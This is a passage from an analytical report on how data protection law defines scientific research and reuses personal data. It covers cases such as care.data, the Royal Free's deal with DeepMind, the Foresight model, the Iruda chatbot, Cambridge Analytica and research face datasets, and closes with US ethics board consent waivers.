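| Commission, November 2025 | Research | Research | Arguable |
| Council draft, February 2026 (no definition) | Research | Research if the staff are free to publish | Probably not |
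| Council draft, April 2026 | Research | Research if the staff are free to publish | Very unlikely |
| Salla | Research | Research | Quite possibly |
| Kaljurand | Research | Doubtful | Not research |
| Exclusion of AI development | Not research | Probably research, since it measures a model without training one | Not research |

Salla's version may be the most generous to secret projects. Under the *Frascati Manual*, results should be transferable, but a business may keep them secret as long as it records them for its own researchers. That makes sense for measuring how much a company spends on R&D, but less sense as a reason to relax the rights of people outside the company, who get nothing in return.

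Confirming that AI training can be research would change little, because the training would still have to meet the general conditions. It would mainly stop regulators from ruling out AI as a category. Excluding AI training from research would be less precise, because it would cover universities that publish everything as well as companies that train models in secret, while leaving a drug company's research unaffected however little the company disclosed.

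### Who wants which definition

Science Europe wants the law to define research by the nature of the activity and its methods, regardless of its expected contribution to innovation. It also wants the definition to uphold transparency, openness and scientific independence. Under this definition, a university's exploratory training would count as research without the university having to promise an application, but a secret pretraining run would not, because it lacks openness.

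Libraries broadly support having a definition. Wyber, writing from the viewpoint of Knowledge Rights 21, which represents libraries, universities and researchers, argues that deleting it would leave regulators and courts to draw the line case by case. He also expects the definition to influence copyright law, where the Commission is considering a harmonised research exception. He points out that the Commission is trying to recruit AI researchers to Europe while some members of Parliament want to exclude their core work from the definition. This is a good argument against a blanket exclusion, but it doesn't show that any particular company's training run is research, since people with the title of researcher also build products.

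Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who wants a broad definition of research, argues that it should depend on purpose, method and contribution to knowledge, not on whether a university or a company does the work. CIPL likewise treats commercial research as research. This position is hard to fault, but a company can still fail Voss's test because nobody outside can see what its work contributes to knowledge.

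EARE (2026), an alliance that campaigns for open data and research, wants a definition that matches "today's innovation reality". It also sees a drafting flaw in the Digital Omnibus, which would give the Data Act, the EU's law on data sharing, a different definition of scientific research from the GDPR's. Knowledge Rights 21 noticed the same mismatch and prefers the GDPR version, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers*. If both definitions survive, a project could count as research when it obtains data under one law but not when it uses them under the other.

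Other business groups have complained about the reform as a whole. In *Digital omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, calls the Commission's proposal largely an "administrative clean-up" that leaves the rules most important to AI businesses mostly intact. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, argues in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the reform has moved in entirely the wrong direction.

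Privacy campaigners are unhappy for the opposite reason. In *AI* (2026), the Austrian group noyb responded to the October mandate by accusing the governments of creating "massive loopholes for AI". If AI developers can get the relief they want from provisions written specifically for AI, they will have less reason to claim that training is research, so a strict definition of research would constrain them less than one might expect from the effort spent drafting it.

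## Reusing data collected for another purpose

The definition of research matters most to an organisation that wants to reuse data it collected for another purpose. If its project counts as research, it can skip the test that the GDPR normally applies to a change of purpose.

### The compatibility test

Article 6(4) of the GDPR sets out this test for a controller that wants to use personal data for a new purpose and has neither consent nor a specific law to rely on. The controller must consider at least five things:

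- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether they include special category data
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation

If a sleep clinic uses its appointment records to decide how many nurses it needs on Mondays, the new use is compatible with the original purpose, even though the records concern health. The two purposes are close, patients would expect the use, and it harms nobody. Offering the same records to a car insurer looking for drivers with sleep apnoea would be incompatible, because the patients came to the clinic in confidence and could lose their cover. Encrypting the files would not change that.

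Suppose a university wants the records to study whether sleep apnoea causes road accidents. The GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose. According to the EDPB, this presumption applies to both the clinic and the university, so neither has to go through the five factors.

The presumption doesn't supply a legal basis for the new use. Under Recital 50, a compatible use needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed the collection, but the EDPB interprets this narrowly. The original basis can carry over only if the controller checks that it suits the research. It often will if the basis was public interest or legitimate interest, but it may well not if people consented to something specific or a law required the controller to collect the data. Health data also need one of the GDPR's exceptions for special category data, and national law may add further conditions.

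In one of the board's examples, the presumption still helps a private institute in two ways. The institute collects public social media posts to study how people write a dialect, and later wants to use them to develop a spelling app for dialect speakers and to study how their writing improves. Because of the presumption, it can skip the compatibility test. It must again weigh its interests against those of the people who wrote the posts, but the board counts the presumption in the institute's favour there too.

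In England, doctors also owe patients a common-law duty of confidence, which has no presumption in favour of research. A doctor may share records with colleagues treating the patient, because the law assumes that patients agree. For research on identifiable records, a hospital generally needs the patient's consent or official approval under regulations from 2002. Much of the dispute in the English cases below is about this duty and specific promises to patients, and the compatibility test hardly comes up.

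### Hospital records and care.data

NHS hospitals in England report every admission and outpatient appointment to a central database called Hospital Episode Statistics, which the NHS uses to plan services and pay hospitals. Patients received no specific promise about the database, and most had probably never heard of it.

In February 2014 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the Staple Inn Actuarial Society, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, had obtained 13 years of these records, covering 47 million patients. The records did not include names. The society used them to estimate how often people develop serious illnesses, which helps insurers price their policies.

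A better definition of research might not have prevented this, because the actuaries had a question, a method and a published report. The Data Protection Act 1998, then in force, also presumed that research was compatible with the original purpose, under much the same conditions about harm and individual decisions as UK law sets now. The actuaries could plausibly have met those conditions, since they wanted averages. But few patients would have agreed that their hospital records were there to help insurers set premiums.

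The society never had to argue the point, because the NHS Information Centre, which ran the database until 2013, approved its request. Nick Partridge, a board member of the centre's successor, the Health and Social Care Information Centre, later reviewed the 3,059 releases the old centre had made between April 2005 and March 2013. Accountants examined about a tenth in detail. Partridge reported in June 2014 that record-keeping had been poor and that in two cases nobody could establish who had received the data. The recipients included reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. He noted that no patient had complained of a breach of confidentiality, but that is weak evidence, since patients can't complain about a release they don't know about.

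The successor body accepted his recommendations and began publishing a register of releases. The Care Act 2014 also allowed it to release data only for health care, adult social care or the promotion of health. This restriction excludes insurers more effectively than the research label does, because it depends on who benefits from the work.

The reforms came too late for care.data, NHS England's plan to copy coded records from every GP practice in England and link them to hospital data. NHS England promised that the data would improve care and that patients could opt out. In January 2014 the NHS sent leaflets to households across England, but many people said they never saw one, and the leaflet did not include an opt-out form. The British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) asked for a delay, and NHS England postponed the scheme a few days before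 the *Telegraph* story. The government closed it in July 2016. The ICO also found that the Health and Social Care Information Centre had failed to act on about 700,000 patients' objections to sharing their data.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust that runs several London hospitals, agreed to give identifiable records on 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, Google's AI company. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app that alerts doctors when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury. The condition can kill quickly, and hospitals often notice it late. The records went back five years and could reveal HIV infections, overdoses and abortions.

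The trust described the transfer as direct care rather than research. Direct care requires neither consent nor an ethics board. This description had some merit, because Streams was meant for the trust's own doctors and used a standard NHS formula, not an experimental AI model. But when DeepMind first received the records, it was still testing the app, and no doctor was using it to treat patients. Julia Powles and Hal Hodson argued in 2017 that the direct-care claim could not cover the many patients who had never had a kidney problem and might never return to the hospital.

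After a year-long investigation, the ICO concluded in July 2017 that the agreement did not comply with data protection law, as The Verge reported in *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data*. The trust had not adequately informed patients, and the ICO was not persuaded that testing the app required 1.6 million people's records. The ICO made the trust sign an undertaking and commission an audit but did not fine it, and the trust went on using Streams.

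Patients had no more success in court. Andrew Prismall, a former patient, brought a data protection claim on behalf of everyone affected, but dropped it after the Supreme Court rejected a similar mass claim against Google in 2021. He then sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information. The High Court threw the case out in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. To represent all 1.6 million people, Prismall had to rely only on facts that applied to every one of them. Some had made a single hospital visit for something minor, or had talked about it publicly, so the court held that not everyone had a viable claim. It did not have to decide whether someone whose HIV status went to DeepMind could have won alone.

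### Foresight

During the pandemic, the NHS obtained the national set of GP records that care.data had failed to create. In 2020 the government directed the NHS to collect coded records from GP practices for Covid-19 planning and research. According to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, the collection was for Covid-19 purposes only and took the full coded history of every patient who had not opted out. The NHS attempted a permanent version in 2021 that collapsed within weeks, but the pandemic collection continued.

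Researchers at University College London and King's College London later used these records, linked to hospital and other data, to train Foresight. The model treats a patient's history as a sequence of events and learns to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the data covered about 57 million people and over 10 billion events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and admissions, between November 2018 and December 2023. The records had no names but kept each person's history together, and NHS England and medConfidential disagreed about whether they were personal data.

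#### The case for the project

The developers' main argument for using everyone's records was that a smaller sample would leave people out. In UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's announcement, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, lead researcher Chris Tomlinson said that national data would represent minority groups and patients with rare diseases, whom research often excludes. The announcement says the hoped-for benefit is to find groups at high risk of conditions such as a heart attack early enough to help them. An earlier version had already predicted patients' health from the records of two NHS trusts.

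According to a set of the researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), they also agreed to use the data only for Covid-19 research and to keep the model and its predictions in the secure data environment. Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing power but could not see the data or the model.

When doctors objected, NHS England told Digital Health News that the GP Profession Advisory Group had reviewed the project's data sharing agreement with a research consortium (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). It said that only approved researchers could work with the records and that NHS staff would check any results before they left the secure environment.

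#### The complaint

The BMA and the RCGP objected through their joint committee on GP computing, which had not known that Covid-19 data were training an AI model. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes and shared the data as patients would expect. According to the RCGP (2025), Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the college, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". The committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England agreed to pause it in June 2025 while its data protection officer carried out a review.

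medConfidential made a more detailed case to the ICO in July. NHS England had promised that its independent advisers would review projects and that GP representatives would review any that used GP data, but the group found no minutes showing that either had considered Foresight. The GP representatives had discussed the wider agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, and Foresight began in 2023. The agreement was for a study of Covid-19 and heart disease. It had since become an umbrella for more than 100 projects that went ahead on the approval of Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the charity behind the consortium. The published register, which dated from Partridge's reforms, did not describe Foresight at all.

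NHS England and its critics may both be right about the approvals, because the advisers had reviewed the agreement but apparently not the project. The security measures protect against leaks, and the model seems never to have left the environment. But these measures don't resolve the GPs' question of whether patients had been led to expect this use.

It is harder to say whether Foresight was Covid research. Covid-19 can damage the heart and other organs, and the pandemic delayed other care, so a study of the pandemic's indirect effects needs long patient histories and many kinds of outcome. But the announcement described Foresight as a general tool for predicting illness and mentioned the Covid limit in one sentence near the end. The model had learned more than 40,000 types of event, most of them unconnected to the virus. A narrower project could have trained a model on the same records to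 predict only Covid-related outcomes chosen in advance.

medConfidential also claimed a breach of purpose limitation, and on this point its argument is weaker. If Foresight was scientific research, UK data protection law presumed it compatible with the pandemic purpose whether or not it had anything to do with Covid. The Covid limit came from the government's direction, the data sharing agreement and the assurances to GPs and patients. The presumption doesn't rewrite any of these, and it doesn't excuse a controller from being fair and open.

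#### Where it stands

Foresight was still on hold in late 2026. *AGD minutes 5th June 2025* (2025) lists it on the agenda of NHS England's independent Advisory Group on Data. According to medConfidential, NHS England also ended the arrangement that let HDR UK approve projects itself. A week later, the advisers reviewed projects that HDR UK had approved but that had not yet started, and declined to support most of them. Eight later passed with rewritten applications, but the advisers warned that any published results had to come from work done for Covid-19 purposes.

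Foresight was not among them. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says the researchers have still not submitted the model for approval. They published a preprint in August 2026. Passages quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* show that before the pause they had trained several versions, one of them on the full dataset, and had begun testing predictions of direct and indirect Covid-19 outcomes. They had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment. NHS England's case study had nevertheless described the model as demonstrating "significant potential benefits", a claim outsiders cannot check.

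The complaint to the ICO seems to have ended without a penalty. According to medConfidential, HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England made all the decisions. The ICO accepted that NHS England was the controller, which ended the case against HDR UK, and also accepted NHS England's view that this was a Covid project. medConfidential disputes this, citing the preprint's statement that people seeking access to the data should first contact HDR UK's data science centre. The group's account is hostile and the investigation report does not appear to be public, so the ICO's reasoning is hard to assess. In its September 2025 response to request *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight.

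### UK Biobank and the pandemic records

UK Biobank is a research database on about half a million volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010. By March 2026, Wes Streeting, then health secretary, had signed a direction that lets UK Biobank receive the volunteers' GP records from the pandemic collection for general health research.

The case for this reuse is much stronger than in the other three examples. When the volunteers joined, they agreed that UK Biobank could use their medical records for research, and many gave blood samples and hours of their time for that purpose. Each GP practice controls its own records, so UK Biobank would otherwise have had to persuade thousands of practices one by one. The government also changed the purpose through a published legal instrument, which GPs and campaigners could read and object to.

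But the NHS had made a second promise about the same records. In 2020 it told GPs to state on their websites that it would use the pandemic collection only for the pandemic. medConfidential reports that the government told practices in 2026 that "no action" was required, which left the old wording in place for patients to read. That was careless, whatever the merits of the direction, because correcting the notice would have been easy. In the same month *The Guardian* reported that researchers had repeatedly posted UK Biobank participants' hospital data online, which made it a bad time to ask for more trust.

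The direction covers only "consented cohorts", groups of people who agreed to take part in research. The campaigners acknowledge this elsewhere, but they go too far when they write that the government can now use the whole pandemic dataset as it likes. Their better argument concerns the second stage they say officials are discussing, which would cover people who never joined a study. The volunteers' consent would not justify that.

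### How a narrow purpose becomes a general one

The use of the pandemic data widened in small steps. The NHS collected GP records to respond to the pandemic, and heart researchers used them because the virus affects the heart. Heart attacks are easier to predict from a person's full history, and a model trained on full histories can predict nearly any illness. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but predicting nearly any illness has little to do with why GPs handed over the records.

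Some researchers openly argue for the wider purpose. Cathie Sudlow, HDR UK's former chief scientist and a co-author of the Foresight preprint, told a parliamentary committee that pandemic-style access to data could help with heart disease, cancer, dementia and other conditions. In evidence quoted by medConfidential, she said these might also be regarded as "global pandemics or UK-wide epidemics". The conditions she listed kill far more people in a normal year than Covid-19 now does, and leaving useful records unused also does harm. medConfidential replies that these are permanent problems, so there is time to ask people and build proper safeguards. That seems right. The pandemic rules were defensible because the need was urgent, but a fifteen-year dementia study can wait for an advisory group's next meeting.

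The Royal Free trust did the opposite and described software testing as care. In each setting the organisation had a reason to prefer the label that carried fewer obligations. That label is care under the duty of confidence, because doctors can share records for treatment without asking the patient, and research under data protection law, which presumes that research is compatible with the purpose the data was collected for.

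While Foresight was in training, NHS England had an example of how to widen a purpose properly. OpenSAFELY, another platform that analyses GP records, also began with Covid-19. According to Pulse, NHS England approved OpenSAFELY's expansion to other research in 2025 and wrote to practices about it in May. The expansion did not require patients' individual consent, but GPs learned of the new purpose from the NHS rather than from a press release about a model already in training. An expiry date in the 2020 direction would have forced the same step for the whole pandemic collection, because ministers would have had to justify keeping the records after the emergency.

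## Research data that ended up in commercial products

Foresight's researchers agreed to keep the model inside the NHS's secure data environment. Few research exemptions require such a restriction. They regulate how researchers handle personal data during a project, but mostly don't regulate what happens to the results.

A research project can produce findings, a dataset and, increasingly, a trained model. Findings rarely threaten anyone's privacy. A paper showing that sleep apnoea causes road accidents identifies no patient, even though a company that makes breathing masks may profit from it. A dataset still contains information about the people studied. A model is in between, because most of what it has learned is general but it may reproduce some of the records.

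In principle, the GDPR's purpose limitation still applies when a company receives research data, so the company has to justify any unrelated commercial use. The rule restricts models less. In a December 2024 opinion, the EU's data protection regulators concluded that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but the finished model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation. In the United States, a company that downloads a public dataset is often bound only by the licence terms and a few state laws. Unless a law or contract also covers what a company makes from the data, the company can use the result for almost anything.

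### Iruda

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, that analysed users' relationships from conversations they submitted from KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging service. In December 2020 the company launched Iruda, a chatbot on Facebook Messenger with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021 after complaints about its racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. By then, users were also asking where the company had got its data.

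South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced its findings on Scatter Lab's chatbot, Iruda, on 28 April 2021. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* explains that Scatter Lab had trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users. The company had also built a database of about 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent to other people, and Iruda chose its replies from it.

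#### Consent and the research rule

Scatter Lab first argued that users had consented. Its apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" as a purpose, and the company treated logging in as agreement. Civic groups objected that the law requires separate consent for each item (Choi, *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*). The commission rejected the defence because nobody could have foreseen Iruda from that phrase in the policies.

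The EDPB's draft guidelines describe an alternative called dynamic consent, in which a controller asks people to consent to each new project once it knows what the project is. Scatter Lab could have done this through its apps, but it would have been much harder to ask the other people in the conversations, who may never have heard of the company.

Scatter Lab also relied on South Korea's research exemption for pseudonymised data, an argument that had some legal support. Kyuhong Park, a partner at a Korean law firm, wrote in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (2021) that the exemption allows companies to pseudonymise data to develop new services.

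The facts were less helpful to the company. The exemption took effect in August 2020, six months into the period for which the commission faulted it. More importantly, Scatter Lab had not deleted or encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in the training messages, according to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The commission concluded that the company had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them.

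The commission reasoned differently about some data that Scatter Lab had published. From October 2019 to January 2021 the company shared AI models on GitHub, a code-sharing website, together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 place names, and revealed people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. The commission found that the company had broken Article 28-2(2), which forbids a controller to include identifying information when it gives pseudonymised data to others. It therefore seems to have accepted that the pseudonymisation rules covered the messages.

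Scatter Lab said its software had removed real names automatically but missed some, Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*. Park considers it almost impossible to find every identifying detail in free text, and would punish only deliberate or grossly negligent failures. That seems fair for a nickname overlooked in a private research file, but publishing people's messages online calls for a higher standard. Someone could have read the 1,431 published sentences in an afternoon.

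#### The penalty, the model and the court case

The commission found eight violations and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, or roughly 15 cents per user. The violations included collecting data on about 200,000 children under 14 without a guardian's consent, using information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and keeping the data of users who had left. The commission's chairman said that even experts had disagreed about the case. Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022) describe the case as the first in South Korea to ask whether AI training goes beyond the purpose for which the data was collected.

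Scatter Lab had already promised in January to discard both the response database and the model once the investigations ended, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. But it would delete the original app conversations only for users who asked. The company also maintained that the model could not leak personal information because it stored data as numbers. That claim was too confident, because researchers had extracted phone numbers from GPT-2, whose weights are also numbers. Scatter Lab launched a new version of Iruda in 2022.

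The commission issued corrective orders in 2021 but seems to have left it to the company to destroy the model. It was stricter in January 2025, in a case with no research defence. Kakao Pay, a payment service, had sent data on 40 million users to Alipay, which used it to build customer scores. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* reports that the commission fined Kakao Pay and ordered Alipay to erase the algorithm. A regulator can therefore act against the product as well as the data, at least when it can identify both.

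Some of the people whose data was used for Iruda without their consent also sued. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that the training was scientific research. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports that the court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person (about $73 to $290) and that Scatter Lab appealed.

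Few people stood to receive this money. South Korean data protection law has no class action for damages, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), so people have to claim individually or join a suit. Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* reported that about 300 people were due to take part when the case began. If all of them had won the highest award, Scatter Lab would have owed about 120 million won. Paying the lowest award to all 600,000 users would have cost 60 billion won.

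In August 2026, South Korea's parliament amended the law to create a legal basis for using personal information to develop AI in the public interest, according to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026).

### Cambridge Analytica

In Iruda's case, one company held the data throughout. The data behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal passed from an academic to a political consultancy, and three organisations had some chance to stop the transfer.

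Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had built a Facebook app for academic research. In 2014 he set up a company, Global Science Research, and, according to the university, repurposed the app for commercial use under a new name and new terms. His client, SCL Elections, a British firm affiliated with Cambridge Analytica, wanted personality profiles of American voters. About 270,000 people installed the app and took a personality test, many for a small payment. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, and it later estimated that the app might have collected data on 87 million people.

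The app's academic origin had practical value. In spring 2014 Facebook began to stop new apps from collecting friends' data, but gave existing apps another year. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) noted in its 2019 complaint against Cambridge Analytica that Kogan's older app still had this access. A political consultancy that registered its own app that summer would have got far less data.

Kogan ran the commercial project through his company, without approval from the university's psychology ethics committee. The committee became involved when he asked to use the company's data for academic work. In 2018 *The Guardian* reported that the committee had refused in 2015, partly because the users' friends had not consented, and had told Kogan that Facebook's approach to consent fell far below the university's expectations. The committee was the only body that examined the ethics of the data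 collection, but SCL already had the data when it refused, so it could only prevent Kogan from writing academic papers about them.

Facebook's rules allowed an app to collect the data but not to sell it or pass it to data brokers. In March 2018 the company said that Kogan had obtained the data through proper channels and then broken its rules by passing it on. Kogan replied that his app's terms had openly claimed the right to sell the data, and that Facebook had never objected. Both accounts can be true, because Facebook had a rule about later use but did not check what happened to data after it left the company's servers. After *The Guardian* first reported the transfer in December 2015, Facebook asked the parties to certify that they had deleted the data and accepted their assurances.

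In December 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had gone bankrupt the year before, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them.

Kogan's deception makes his case an imperfect guide to ordinary research, since the FTC alleged that the app falsely told users it would not collect their names. But another case from the same university shows that restrictions on research data can fail without deception. David Stillwell and Michal Kosinski ran myPersonality, a Facebook quiz whose users could choose to share their data for research. The researchers removed the names and gave other scholars access to data on more than three million people, on condition that the scholars did not use it for profit. *New Scientist* reported in May 2018 that about 280 people at nearly 150 institutions had registered for access, including employees of Google and Microsoft. For four years, anyone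 could also access the data with a username and password available online.

### Faces collected for research

Facial recognition researchers, by contrast, published their data on purpose. Software needs many pictures of each of many people to learn to tell whether two photographs show the same person. In the 2010s, researchers collected such pictures from the web and shared them so that others could compare methods on the same data.

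| Dataset | Who released it | What it contained | Permitted use | Companies that reporters or courts linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | Microsoft, 2016 | About 10 million photos of nearly 100,000 people | Non-commercial research | IBM, Alibaba, Nvidia, SenseTime, Megvii |
| MegaFace | University of Washington, from 2015 | In its larger version, 4.7 million photos of about 672,000 people | Non-commercial research and education | Google, Amazon, Tencent, SenseTime |
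| Diversity in Faces | IBM, 2019 | About 1 million photos with measurements of facial features | Research, on request | Amazon, Microsoft |

Microsoft chose mostly public figures for MS-Celeb-1M, but the artist Adam Harvey found that they included journalists and privacy campaigners. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that the companies in the table had cited the dataset in their papers. SenseTime and Megvii, two Chinese firms, supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where the government was using surveillance against the Uyghur population. Microsoft withdrew the dataset in 2019, saying it had been meant for academic purposes and that the employee who ran the site had left.

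The evidence for commercial use is weaker than the list of companies suggests. A paper by Alibaba's staff shows that they tested a method on the data, which the licence might permit as research, but doesn't show that the photographs helped to train a product. But a company can use a research dataset to choose a method and then train the commercial version on its own photographs, which gives it much of the benefit without clearly breaking the licence.

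The people pictured in MegaFace had little control over how their photos were used. The photos came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, where users had posted them under licences that allowed reuse. In 2019 *The New York Times* traced some to a mother who had uploaded pictures of her children in 2005. She had chosen to share the pictures, but her children had not, and none of them knew that companies were using the pictures to test facial recognition.

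IBM made the Diversity in Faces dataset because commercial systems made more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men, and researchers needed more varied faces to find out why. NBC News found that photographers could have a picture removed only by sending IBM a link to it, but IBM would not publish a list of the pictures it had used. Two Illinois residents sued Amazon and Microsoft for obtaining the dataset, under a state law that requires consent for collecting face measurements. The companies won in 2022 because the relevant conduct had not happened mainly in Illinois. The evidence also showed that a Microsoft contractor and an intern had downloaded the dataset and found it unsuitable.

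Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan (2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three face or person-recognition datasets, including Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M. Researchers went on using MS-Celeb-1M after Microsoft took it down, because other sites had copies and other teams had built cleaned-up versions. Programmers had also published models trained on it, some under licences that allowed commercial use. Someone could put such a model into a product without seeing Microsoft's terms.

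### Non-profit collections of the web

The datasets used to train today's AI models are far larger, and many began with Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has copied billions of web pages since 2007 and gives the copies away. The Mozilla Foundation reported in 2024 that at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on Common Crawl data. A filtered version of that data made up about 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

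Common Crawl has never restricted its archive to academics, so companies that train on it do not break a research-only promise. Critics object that its non-profit status and value to scholars make the collecting look more acceptable than if the companies had done it themselves. In November 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each given the organisation $250,000 in 2023. It also found that articles remained in the archive after publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove them and been told that this was under way. Common Crawl denied misleading anyone. The investigation concerned news articles, but a person who wants an old blog post removed faces the same difficulty and has less power to insist.

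LAION, the German non-profit that won the Hamburg copyright case, built its image dataset from links and captions in Common Crawl's archive. Stability AI, a British company, helped to fund LAION and used the dataset to train its commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. In 2022 the technology writer Andy Baio called this pattern "data laundering". The phrase implies intent, which is hard to prove, since LAION's founders said they wanted to give ordinary researchers the kind of data that only large companies had. Whatever the founders' motives, a company can help to fund a research dataset, use it commercially and leave a non-profit to answer complaints about the collection.

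In 2025, Rachel Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image links and captions that an academic consortium had released for research in 2023. They examined about 0.1% of it and found images of credit cards, passports and birth certificates, and more than 800 job applications that they could match to real people. The consortium had run face-blurring software, but the auditors estimated that it had missed about 102 million faces. The licence did not prohibit commercial use, and *MIT Technology Review* reported that people had downloaded the dataset more than two million times.

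Nobody knows how many of those downloads led to a commercial model. Developers of the most capable models now disclose little about their sources, so linking a particular non-profit dataset to a particular product is often harder in 2026 than it was for GPT-3. These developers also have their own web crawlers and licensed archives, and may depend less on public datasets than they used to.

### Science's benefits and the data behind them

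Defenders of these transfers usually argue that this is how science benefits society. Governments pay for research partly in the hope that companies will turn it into useful products, and few people object when a university's discovery becomes a drug. Open datasets also help small firms and poorer universities that cannot collect their own, and they allow outside scrutiny. Hong and her colleagues could examine CommonPool because anyone could download it, while outsiders cannot examine a large AI company's private collection. A rule that drove everyone to collect data privately could leave people worse off.

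A drug company that sells a new heart medicine is selling what its trial discovered, and it gains no right to sell the patients' files. In the Iruda and Cambridge Analytica cases, the valuable thing was the personal data, women's messages in one and profiles of identifiable voters in the other. Scatter Lab could have published everything it learned about conversation without giving anyone the messages. So the comparison with drug trials supports the free use of findings, but gives little support to a company that wants the records.

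A better reply from AI developers is that a model needs the data itself and no published finding could replace it. This is true, but it is an argument for letting developers use personal data, and they can make that argument openly when they justify their own collection. It doesn't explain why a company should face an easier test because a university or non-profit collected the data first. Under the GDPR, the company can still rely on legitimate interest and accept the duties that follow. People who would have objected to a company copying their photographs have as much reason to object when the company gets them from a research dataset.

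The test is useful only before the data are released. Microsoft could delete its own copy of MS-Celeb-1M but had no way to recall the others, and the FTC issued its order against Cambridge Analytica after the 2016 election and after the firm had collapsed. Before releasing personal data, researchers could ask whether the people in the data would have any claim against a company that used the data. If the answer is no, they can publish their findings and methods and let others work on the data in a secure environment. This is less convenient and slows some replication, but it keeps the data with someone who can still delete them.

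## Research without consent and the ethics boards that approve it

American ethics boards often review a study before the researchers get the data, so their record is some of the best evidence of what advance review can achieve.

### How a board waives consent

Suppose the hospital with 40,000 former patients now has a federal grant for its heart failure study, so that both HIPAA and the Common Rule apply. Under the Common Rule, the researchers work through three questions:

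1. Do the data concern living people whom the researchers could readily identify? If not, the study doesn't count as research on people, so removing names and other identifiers can avoid review altogether.
2. Does the study fall into an exempt category?
3. If it isn't exempt, does it meet the conditions for waiving consent?

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets five conditions for a waiver, and HIPAA has three of its own. Where both rules apply, a study must meet both sets of conditions.

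| What the board must decide | Common Rule, 46.116(f) | HIPAA, 164.512(i) |
|---|---|---|
| How risky is the study? | No more than minimal risk of harm or discomfort | No more than minimal risk to privacy, with plans to protect and destroy identifiers and a written promise not to reuse the data |
| Could the researchers ask people? | The research could not practicably be carried out without the waiver | Same test |
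| Do they need these data? | The research could not practicably be carried out without identifiable data | The research could not practicably be conducted without the health information |
| Would the waiver harm people's rights or welfare? | It must not | No separate test |
| Will people find out later? | Researchers must tell them more afterwards, whenever appropriate | No requirement |

Under the Common Rule, if someone has refused a request for broad consent to future research on their data, an ethics board also can't waive their consent to that use.

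The second condition causes much of the uncertainty, because neither rule defines "practicably". The research must be unworkable without the waiver, not just less convenient. SACHRP (2008), the committee that advises HHS on protecting research participants, recommended that boards not decide this on convenience, cost or speed alone. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' summary of the committee's advice, one key question is whether requiring consent would compromise the study's scientific validity.

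By that standard, a study of 300 patients who visit the clinic every month shouldn't get a waiver, since a nurse could ask them at their next appointment. The heart failure study probably should, because many of the 40,000 patients will have moved or become too ill to reply, and leaving them out could bias the result.

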